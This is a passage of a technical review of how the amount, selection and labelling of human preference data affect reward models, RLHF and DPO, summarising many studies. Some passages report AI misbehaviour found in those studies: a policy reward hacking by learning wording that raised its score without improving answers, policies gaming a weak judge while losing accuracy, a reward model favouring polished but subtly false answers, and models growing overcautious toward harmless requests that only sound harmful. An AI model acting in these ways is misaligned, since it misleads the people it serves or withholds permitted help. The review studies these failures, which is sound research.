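The gain from doubling the data varies with the dataset and the model, so a point per doubling is not a general rule. Shen and colleagues, who ran the flipped-label experiments described earlier, also trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each doubling added between 2.4% and 4.7% on average, depending on the model. The other three datasets gave smaller gains. Within each dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones did.

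The datasets also differed in how redundant they were. A model needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of its final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's conversations. The datasets ranked in the same order for every model.

These scores come from held-out pairs in the same dataset. As an outside check, the team used RewardBench, a collection of test pairs on chat, reasoning and safety. More data often did not improve the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the number of examples. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 SafeRLHF examples beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety.

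Held-out accuracy can rise with more comparisons for at least two reasons. The reward model may be learning something general about good answers, or it may be learning the habits of one group of annotators and one set of response generators. Only the first would improve its accuracy on a test set built with different annotators and generators.

Accuracy also depends on how the pairs are built. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares pairs built from two sampled responses with pairs built from 16, where the best response is paired with either a random one or the worst. With 16 responses, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built from two. However, generating 16 responses for each of 2,048 prompts takes twice as much computing as generating two for each of 8,192.

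In that experiment, the language model was frozen, and training adjusted only a final layer that weighs the model's existing features. Accuracy still rose with more data, so a learning curve can rise without the model forming new internal features. The additional comparisons may only improve the estimate of which existing features people care about.

### WorldPM: 15 million votes

The largest published curve for a single source comes from *WorldPM* (2025), by Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. They took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and labeled the answer with more net votes as preferred, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra vote. They trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters in a single pass over the data and tracked the loss on outside test sets, which they sorted into three types.

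| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spot planted errors and polished answers that miss the question | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: pick the correct answer in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following (six tests) | No generalization on any test | Falls weakly on two, rises on harder ones | Falls on all six |
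| Subjective: match the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the number of comparisons cut it by a similar proportion. On the objective tests, the largest model learned something from the same 15 million pairs that the smallest could not. Any claim about what a model can learn from later data therefore needs to specify the model's size.

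Wang and colleagues point to style as a reason for the apparent plateau in the subjective result, which is a more plausible explanation than the models having nothing left to learn. Forum voters and chatbot users have somewhat different preferences, and as training went on the models gave less weight to length and formatting, which many chatbot users like. When the team adjusted the scores for style, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one in most cases. The adjustment did not produce a downward trend with more data, and the team leaves the reason open. Overconfidence alone can't explain it, because the adjustment also rescales the scores.

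The team fine-tuned two versions of the 72-billion-parameter model, one with the forum training and one without, on about 7,000 expert-labeled comparisons. Accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, was 66.7% with the forum training and 64.8% without. So the forum pairs had taught the model something useful for subjective judgments, even though its loss on subjective tests had shown no trend. The benefit shrank to 0.8 points when the team fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons instead, which suggests that this larger set overlapped a good deal with the forum pairs.

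In earlier pilot runs with 800,000 pairs, a model trained only on the mathematics forum scored about as well on general preference tests as one trained on all of StackExchange, with 62.9% against 62.8% on the Chatbot Arena votes. Oversampling rare programming topics also made little difference. These results suggest that the lessons apply across topics, which favors sharpening. But the benchmarks average over fairly common requests, so they are a poor test of rare topics.

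#### The drop at 12.6 million pairs

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped. At the same moment, the gradient, which determines the size and direction of each parameter update, briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and interpret it as a sign that the model had learned a more general representation of preference.

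That could be right, but the evidence is one event in one run. The model trained on each pair only once, so simple repetition can't explain the drop. The spike shows that the parameters received an unusually large update, but not what the model learned from it. A change in the mix of pairs or a quirk of the optimization might produce a similar pattern. A second run with the data in a different order would help distinguish these explanations.

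An abrupt improvement in general judgment should also show up on the outside tests. The team describes smooth trends there, but a late jump would be easy to miss because their plots use a logarithmic axis, where everything after 12.6 million pairs takes up only a quarter of the width of one doubling. They also fine-tuned from versions of the model saved at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and substantial gains had already appeared at 5 million.

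If the team's reading is correct, the event would be a clear case of the model learning something new from late data. We would still learn little from it about rare distinctions, because a drop visible in the average loss must involve many pairs at once.

#### What the model was learning in the meantime

In the same study, the team split their held-out forum pairs by whether voters preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy was 82% very early in training and stayed there. Where they preferred the shorter answer, accuracy began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

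From the start, the model relied on length more than the voters did. Over millions of pairs, it relied on length less. That change alone should have lowered accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won, because relying on length had helped there. Accuracy on those pairs didn't drop, so the model must also have become better at judging content.

This roughly matches the new-distinctions account, which predicts accuracy improving late on one group of pairs while staying flat on another. The match is imperfect because content already influenced the model's choices early on. A model that judged by length alone would have got every shorter-answer pair wrong, but this one got 57% right. The later comparisons made its content judgments either stronger or finer, and the split doesn't show which. The shorter-answer pairs are also a large group, so the same method would have to work on much smaller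 groups to settle anything about rare cases.

The choice of judge also affects the curve. The team had each saved version of the reward model pick the best of 256 responses, then gave the picks to two automatic judges. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions call for the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions explicitly call for concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million. A developer who used only AlpacaEval would have stopped collecting data with about one-seventeenth as many pairs as one who used only Arena-Hard.

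### Volume or curation

WorldPM used forum votes with little cleaning. By contrast, for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after an elaborate clean-up.

The clean-up had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked labels under a strict protocol, with access to search engines and other tools. The team then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and took similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labeled these, guided by human-checked examples of the same kind. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage extended the method to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The team kept a pair if the current reward model's prediction matched its existing label, and used language models to judge the rest.

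To separate the effects of volume and curation, the team ran tests on an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs and found that adding pairs helped only if they were curated. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced no improvement over the model trained on the small starting set. Curated pairs kept raising the score, with the biggest gains in the second stage, which had the most pairs.

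Smaller experiments within the first round show which part of the clean-up did the work. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, which is probably noise. Filtering by people added 2.3. In a separate test the help that people received made most of the difference:

| What annotators had to work with | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new data | 71.0 | |
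| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each row used a different sample of pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point difference in the second row could therefore come from sampling alone, but sampling can't explain all of the 3.2-point difference.

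The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The company's earlier model of the same size, trained on the 80,000-pair dataset used as the starting point here, averaged 69.1. The gain is about 2 points per doubling over the roughly eight doublings from 80,000 to 26 million pairs. That is about twice the rate in the early studies, though the tests differ, so the comparison is loose. The result is consistent with the idea that choosing pairs near the model's mistakes keeps late data from becoming redundant. The early part of the curve was steep here too. In a preliminary run, about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

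A filter that keeps the pairs whose labels match a reward model's rankings also passes on that model's preferences, so it does not select only for quality. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with their forum data. They used an existing reward model to sort the pairs, then trained new models separately on the pairs whose labels matched its rankings and on those whose labels did not. The first group of models scored about 85% on RewardBench and the second about 16% to 20%, close to what they would score by reversing the first group's choices. After this sorting, the label on each pair is in effect the filter's ranking or its reverse, regardless of why the voters chose as they did.

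Liu and colleagues found that flipping the labels on 14 million discarded pairs and adding them back raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels may well have been wrong, but training on the flipped pairs also makes the model more likely to agree with the system that discarded them. That system is based on careful human labels, which is a good reason to trust it on ordinary questions but a weaker one where people legitimately differ, because it can treat a real minority opinion as an error and flip the label.

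WorldPM's plateau on subjective tests probably has more to do with forum votes than with subjective preferences. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 62.2% and the new one 77.3%. More data can therefore improve the prediction of subjective choices when the data include the right kind of choice.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Length and formatting bias reward models well beyond StackExchange. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, compares each correct answer with a wrong one under three conditions. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, the styles match in the normal condition, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard condition.

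| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 64.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

INF-ORM averages 75%, but its accuracy depends heavily on style. It is right more than nine times out of ten when style points toward the correct answer and about half the time when style points away from it. From the earlier Skywork model to the later one, accuracy rose by 37 points in the hard condition and 21 in the normal one, so the additional data did much more than improve on cases the earlier model already handled well.

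OpenAI's 2020 reward models for summaries had the same weakness. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for other people. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

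Splitting the test data in other ways reveals different failures. Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, above the average person's 75%, but in its three most confident mistakes it preferred a polished but subtly false answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. As chatbots improve, a larger share of the pairs that developers collect will be like this, so a reward model can score lower on new test data even if it hasn't become worse.

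In WorldPM, the later data seem to have made the models worse in one respect. Their ability to recognize harmful content improved and then leveled off, but late in training their loss began to rise on requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing caution. A single combined safety score would have mostly obscured both trends.

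### The ceiling set by disagreement

Some of the flattening occurs because people disagree about which response is better, so no model can predict every label. Researchers in the OpenAI summary study agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model could be more accurate than this, though such agreement rates are commonly treated as the upper limit.

Say a share $q$ of annotators prefers the more popular response in some pair. A model that always picks the popular response matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability $q$, and no model can do better. Two annotators agree with each other less often than that, with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, because either of them might hold the minority view. If $a$ is the average rate of agreement over all pairs, the ceiling on accuracy lies somewhere in the range

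$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two people agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting one person's choices is between 73% and 84%. It is 84% if every pair is about equally contentious, with 84% of people on one side. It is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Both cases give the same agreement rate, so telling them apart requires several judgments per pair.

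In Anthropic's data, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the pairs they both judged. The largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model can do better than a single annotator because individual annotators' mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

Random labeling errors in the test set make improvements in accuracy look smaller. If 16% of test labels go against the better response at random, a model that picks the better response 80% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 70.4%, and one that picks it 90% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 77.2%. The real gain of 10 points appears as 6.8 points, so every learning curve looks about a third flatter than it should. Noise in the training labels harms accuracy much less, as the experiments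 with flipped labels showed.

Label noise can't fully explain diminishing returns, since Aouad and colleagues saw a similar flattening when a single reward model supplied perfectly consistent labels. But noise does limit how well accuracy measures what a model learns from later examples. Where annotators split evenly, a model scores about 50% even if it has learned exactly who prefers which answer and why. A better test for those pairs would compare the model's predicted probability with the split among annotators, which again requires several judgments per pair.

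## RLHF and DPO: win rates as the number of comparisons grows

Reward models tend to become more accurate as the number of comparisons grows, if the comparisons are good. Policies improve less consistently. Several teams saw a policy improve quickly and then hardly at all, and a few saw it get worse.

RLHF uses two sets of prompts. The first yields the comparisons that train the reward model. The policy then trains on the second, with the reward model scoring its responses. Some of these curves show the effect of enlarging the second set, which adds training but no new information about what people prefer. A plateau in those curves can't show that collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

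### More practice with the same reward model

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI studied this second stage. They collected more than 200,000 practice prompts for a policy with 9 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then barely changed.

They also varied how many responses the policy wrote to each prompt. Its average scores on five tests were:

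| | Reward model with 9 billion parameters | Reward model with 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 responses per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 responses per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Going from 4 responses to 16 added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one, which is probably noise. The score on a separate test of general chat quality dropped sharply at 16 responses.

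Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model cause the plateau, though they also mention the training algorithm as a possible cause. Their results give some support to the second explanation. Using the reward model to pick the best of several finished responses raised scores much more than training did, so the reward model could identify better responses than the policy learned to write.

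Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the decline probably isn't just due to a small reward model missing the mistakes that a large policy still makes. Perhaps the largest policy had less left to gain. These tests have correct answers, so the results are weak evidence about preferences.

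The results were different when the team added labels instead of practice. They trained reward models on solutions to as many as 11,000 math questions, with each solution labeled for correctness. Performance rose almost linearly as they went from an eighth of the questions to the full set. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a much larger increase in training prompts at ByteDance, adding 5 million to an original 1 million. Their smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on an in-house test with both the original and the expanded set.

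For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's response above a reference answer that was supposed to be very good. The team read these responses and found that many were worse than the reference. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, a failure known as reward hacking.

The team then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, where hacking was least common. This, together with an early emphasis on mathematics and programming, raised the score to 38.8. For the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, human evaluators' ratings rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

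Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% and then 50% lowered performance again. The team concludes that good prompts are scarce, which may be true, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. They had ranked the prompts by how little the reward model overrated the responses, so each increase added prompts on which the reward model was easier to hack. Random samples of 10%, 20% and 50% would have been a better test of quantity.

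Scores stopped improving sooner on tasks with less reliable feedback. When a program could check the answer, for example by running code, scores rose for the whole training run. When a reward model had the correct answer for reference, they rose until about step 2,800. Without the correct answer, they peaked around step 2,100 and then fell.

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance also grouped prompts by how much the wording varied across five responses per prompt. A reward model without reference answers gave nearly equal scores to similarly worded responses, while program-based checks still separated them. This matters for rare distinctions, such as when a dangerous answer differs from a safe one only by a missing sentence. Such a reward model may hardly penalize the dangerous answer, and more training against that model won't help.

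### New prompts and repeated ones

With DPO, every additional pair brings its own label, so DPO's learning curves bear more directly on what comparisons teach.

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets into about 67,000 training pairs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the pool, three times each with different random samples. A language model then judged the trained models' answers against the original model's on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Each trained model's score was its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

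The tuned models were ahead of the original model by 15 points on average and by 19 at the peak. The rise was uneven, with a marked dip at 60% of the data and then a rebound. Ties became rarer as the data grew, then more common again at 100%. Bernardelle and Demartini suggest that beyond some threshold, more data may no longer make the two models easier to tell apart.

Results from 80 questions are weak evidence for the dip. If a third of the comparisons are ties, a single run's score has a standard error of about 6 points, even if both parts of each question are counted as independent. All three runs used the same questions, so averaging them removes only part of the error. The paper cites a correlation of 0.94 between two of the runs as a reason to take the dip more seriously. However, the p-value it reports fits six data points better than five, so the calculation probably includes the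 untrained model. Including it would inflate the correlation, because every run scores zero for that model by definition.

The comparison between datasets is more informative:

| Training data | Training pairs | Average lead over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 4.9 |
| Questions and answers (OpenOrca) | 10,320 | 3.9 |
| Questions and answers (UltraFeedback) | 50,880 | 7.6 |
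| All three | 67,248 | 15.4 |

The full pool has a third more pairs than UltraFeedback but gave twice the lead. If UltraFeedback's curve had flattened because the model had learned all it could from preferences, adding 16,000 pairs from elsewhere should not have helped this much.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a training report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested the effects of new prompts and repeated prompts separately. Scores on several benchmarks rose noticeably as the number of distinct prompts grew. The team then enlarged UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, by forming more pairs from the same responses without adding prompts. On average, training on 383,000 pairs worked about as well as training on 64,000, and scores fell slightly on three benchmarks, including AlpacaEval.

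In that second experiment, the sixfold increase in pairs added hardly any new text. The result shows that recombining old responses helps little, but the experiment didn't test new responses to old prompts. In a separate test, average performance improved when some of the responses came from the model being trained. Prompts that weren't in the model's earlier training on example answers also worked slightly better than prompts that were.

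*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment, which trained a model to write sonnets. Training on 325 preference pairs built from 65 prompts gave no gain, and training on 65 pairs, each with a different prompt, gave only a slight one. These differences are too small to be strong evidence.

### What the two responses contrast

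*Olmo 3* (2025), a later report on open models from the same institute, shows that the best amount of preference data varies by task. In most of its pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point.

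The team also compared different sources of pairs, using the average of nine benchmarks:

| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| The institute's older preference data | 55.5 |
| Stronger models writing the responses and a stronger model judging them | 55.4 |
| The same, plus responses from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always as the loser | 57.4 |
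| Large model's response preferred to small model's | 57.6 |
| The last two sources combined | 60.4 |

Better writers and a better judge didn't help at first. The team thinks that nearly all the responses had become good, so the winner and the loser no longer differed in any useful way. Bringing back bad responses made the difference clear again.

The last row suggests that one kind of contrast can still help after another has stopped helping. However, about 70% of the gain over the large-versus-small pairs comes from a single benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

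More contrast between paired responses doesn't always improve performance. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the policy wrote between 5 and 200 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. When the best response was paired with the worst, as is usual practice, performance fluctuated or declined as the number of responses grew.

The team then changed only the choice of pairs. They used 200 responses per prompt and picked winners and losers at set distances from the average score. For one 8-billion-parameter model, pairing a winner two standard deviations above the average with a loser two below gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. When the loser was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was 34.6%.

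Xiao and colleagues turned this into a practical rule for building preference pairs. The winner is the best of all the responses, and the loser is the worst of just five. Under this rule, performance rose with the number of responses, up to a point. The prompts and the reward model hadn't changed, so the earlier plateau came from how the team had built the pairs.

### Labeling while the policy learns

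Comparisons also become less useful as the policy trains. Annotators usually compare responses from the model before preference training. As the policy improves, it stops writing such responses, so the old labels give less information about which of its current responses are better.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on example answers but not on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts, each for a single comparison, and processed them in batches of 64.

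The choices came from a reward model instead of people, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It turned the scores of two responses into a Bradley-Terry probability that one would be preferred, then drew the simulated choice at random with that probability.

The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Which model writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the policy learns |
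|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original model | Two random responses | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The most recently retrained policy | Two random responses | After every 400 batches (25,600 labels) |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Two random responses out of sixteen | After every batch of 64 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | The pair out of sixteen responses with the most disagreement | After every batch of 64 |

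Offline RLHF is the standard procedure, and periodic RLHF repeats it. At the end of each period, periodic RLHF trains a new reward model and a new policy from scratch on all the labels collected so far, and the new policy generates the next responses for labeling. More frequent retraining would help further but soon requires a lot of compute.

Online RLHF avoids the restarts by making a small update to both models after each batch. The policy learns from the labeled pair and also from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. It then does the same with another 64 prompts, for which it relies on the reward model alone. In each pair, the update changes the probability of response $y$ in proportion to

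$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ beats the other response $y'$. Leave out $\varepsilon$ for a moment. If $p$ is 0.7, $y$ gets a weight of +0.2 and becomes more likely, while $y'$ gets −0.2 and becomes less likely. The pushes up and down are equally strong. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while under rules like this and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which makes the upward push slightly stronger, prevented the collapse.

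All four algorithms also keep the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions rather than to the original model. The policy can therefore drift far from the original, so a fixed limit on divergence can't explain why the offline curve flattens.

#### How disagreement picks the pair

Information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model. They all learn from the same labels, but each starts from different random weights and includes a fixed random component. Their predictions converge only where the labels are enough to determine the answer.

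Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every network $z$ gives a probability $p_z$ that the first response wins, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which these probabilities vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

Suppose that all 100 networks give 50% for one pair. They agree that the pair is a toss-up, so the variance is zero and they would learn little from a label. For another pair, half of them give 10% and half give 90%. The average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and either label will be strong evidence against half of the networks. A single reward model might give 50% for both pairs, so it wouldn't show which one is worth an annotator's time.

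One of the team's example prompts is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral," where the choice depends on the content of the answer.

#### The measured gain

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. The periodic version best isolates the effect of stale responses, because it differs from offline RLHF mainly in that a newer policy generates the responses. Choosing pairs by disagreement raised the win rate further.

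Several features of the experiment make the result look better than it otherwise would. The same simulated judge supplied the labels and computed the final win rates, so the policy gets credit for learning any quirks of that judge. The labels contain random noise but come from one consistent set of scores, unlike labels from a group of annotators with different values. The test used 1,000 prompts, which is enough to detect a large difference in average quality but too few to detect rare distinctions. Asghari and colleagues also deliberately leave out many details another team would need to reproduce the work.

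#### The thousandfold projection

The paper's boldest number is a projection that 1 million well-chosen labels would do as much as 1 billion offline ones. To get it, the team fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit. When $n = a$, the win rate is 50%, so the policy is no better than the original model. As $n$ grows beyond $a$, the gap to 100% shrinks as a power law, faster for larger $b$.

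Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match $n$ well-chosen ones. The ratio between the two numbers grows in proportion to

$$n^{\,b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}\,-\,1}$$

A gain of about 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. The gain therefore keeps growing as long as both power laws hold.

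But the offline data stop at 200,000 labels, and the projection extends that curve by a factor of 5,000, so small errors in the fit become very large. If the offline curve passed through the same point at 200,000 labels but had a 10% larger exponent, it would reach the target at about 460 million labels, and the projected gain would be 460 instead of 1,000.

The formula also lets the win rate approach 100%, which can't be right. If the original model already gives the correct one-word answer to a prompt, no policy can do better than a tie. If that happens on 5% of prompts and a tie counts as half a win, the ceiling is 97.5%. Under the square-root-log law from Aouad and colleagues, progress would also eventually become slower than any power law. The thousandfold gain depends mostly on the chosen formula, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured.

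### Does disagreement find better comparisons?

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested a related method that chooses which prompts to label, as well as which pair of responses. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each network in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely spread, the prompt goes to the labeler, but if they mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label.

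The table shows final win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, with the number of labels in parentheses. SEA is an earlier method that also uses an ensemble to choose pairs.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

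AERO outperformed ordinary online DPO with about half as many labels. Its main advantage over SEA is that it used fewer labels, since the two differ clearly in quality only on the Qwen model.

As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeler but chose them at random. For a given number of labels, random selection did worse in all three pairs of runs, so selecting by disagreement did find more useful prompts. A reward model again supplied the labels, this time without noise.

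*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected pairs in online DPO, using policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Active selection didn't improve win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. It did seem to protect one fragile 2-billion-parameter model from collapsing in some runs.

This method first picks the prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap between the scores the policy implies. It doesn't measure disagreement within an ensemble, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Responses may be unpredictable just because a prompt has many good answers. A large gap means the policy already ranks the pair confidently, and DPO learns little from such a pair unless the ranking is wrong. The result is therefore evidence against this selection rule more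 than against active selection in general.

In the same experiments, policies judged by a weak reward model often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. A learning curve based only on that judge would have looked excellent and missed the drop in accuracy.

### Stale pairs or exhausted preferences

In the DeepMind experiment, choosing different pairs helped a great deal with the same prompts and the same simulated judge, so there was still more to learn from people's preferences. A better-chosen set less than a tenth the size would have matched the 200,000 offline labels. Xiao and colleagues also got past a plateau by changing only the pairs.

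Most of the plateau in average scores therefore seems to come from stale or uninformative pairs. In the studies that only added practice prompts, unreliable reward models and the training algorithm are more likely causes. All of these results can be explained without assuming that the models had run out of preferences to learn.

Gains still slow even with well-chosen pairs, since the curve fitted to information-directed exploration also flattens. Oh and colleagues argue that capable models need little from preference training beyond a change of style, which they can learn from random pairs. This may be roughly true for common requests, and it would explain why larger policies gained less in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

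It is less clear what the models learned from the better-chosen labels. Models in an ensemble can disagree about a pair because earlier labels didn't cover the difference that decides it, and a new label then lets them learn a new distinction. They can also disagree because their estimates of how much a familiar quality matters are still rough, in which case the label makes those estimates more precise. Both would raise the win rate, and the DeepMind team didn't break down its results by type of request.

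Their algorithm also chooses only which responses to compare, not which prompts to use. A distinction that matters on one prompt in 10,000 would come up about 20 times in the set of 200,000, however well the algorithm picks the pairs. The team lists choosing the prompts as future work.

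## Experiments that select, remove or relabel preference pairs

The algorithms that Asghari and colleagues compared chose pairs before anyone had labeled them. Researchers can also take a finished dataset, remove some pairs or change their labels, and train again. If a model trained on a tenth of the pairs scores as well as one trained on all of them, the other nine tenths added nothing to that score, though they may have taught the model something the score doesn't measure.

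In the earlier example, forty of the dataset's 50,000 pairs concern a dangerous combination of medicines. A random tenth of the dataset would contain about four of these and would miss all forty less than 2% of the time. A rule that keeps only certain kinds of pairs could easily drop all forty.

These experiments also need a random subset of the same size for comparison. If training on a random tenth of the pairs matches the score from the full set, the dataset just has more pairs than are needed to reach that score. If the selected tenth matches that score but the random tenth doesn't, the selection rule has kept unusually useful pairs or removed harmful ones.

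### Keeping the clearest pairs

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, kept pairs with a large margin, meaning that the chosen response scores far above the rejected one. They measured the margin in two ways. One set of scores came from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. The other came from a 3-billion-parameter policy that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. They turned the two margins into probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the label was right, then combined them:

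$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to only 0.5. The two margins were only weakly correlated, so the rule leaves out many pairs that one of the two scorers would have kept.

The team then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. They used both the original dataset and a version in which Llama wrote the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

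| Training pairs | Base model, original responses | Instruct model, original responses | Base model, Llama's responses | Instruct model, Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| 6,000 at random | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| 6,000 selected | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

The selected tenth beat the full set in all four cases, by 1 to 4 points. But the full set beat the random tenth every time, usually by 5 points or more. The discarded pairs therefore had some value, and they lowered the score only when added to the selected tenth.

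The advantage of selection over using the full set varied by model, from 8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Selection also helped when the policy wrote new responses in each of three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs per round gave the instruct model a 48.5% win rate, compared with 44.5% using all the pairs.

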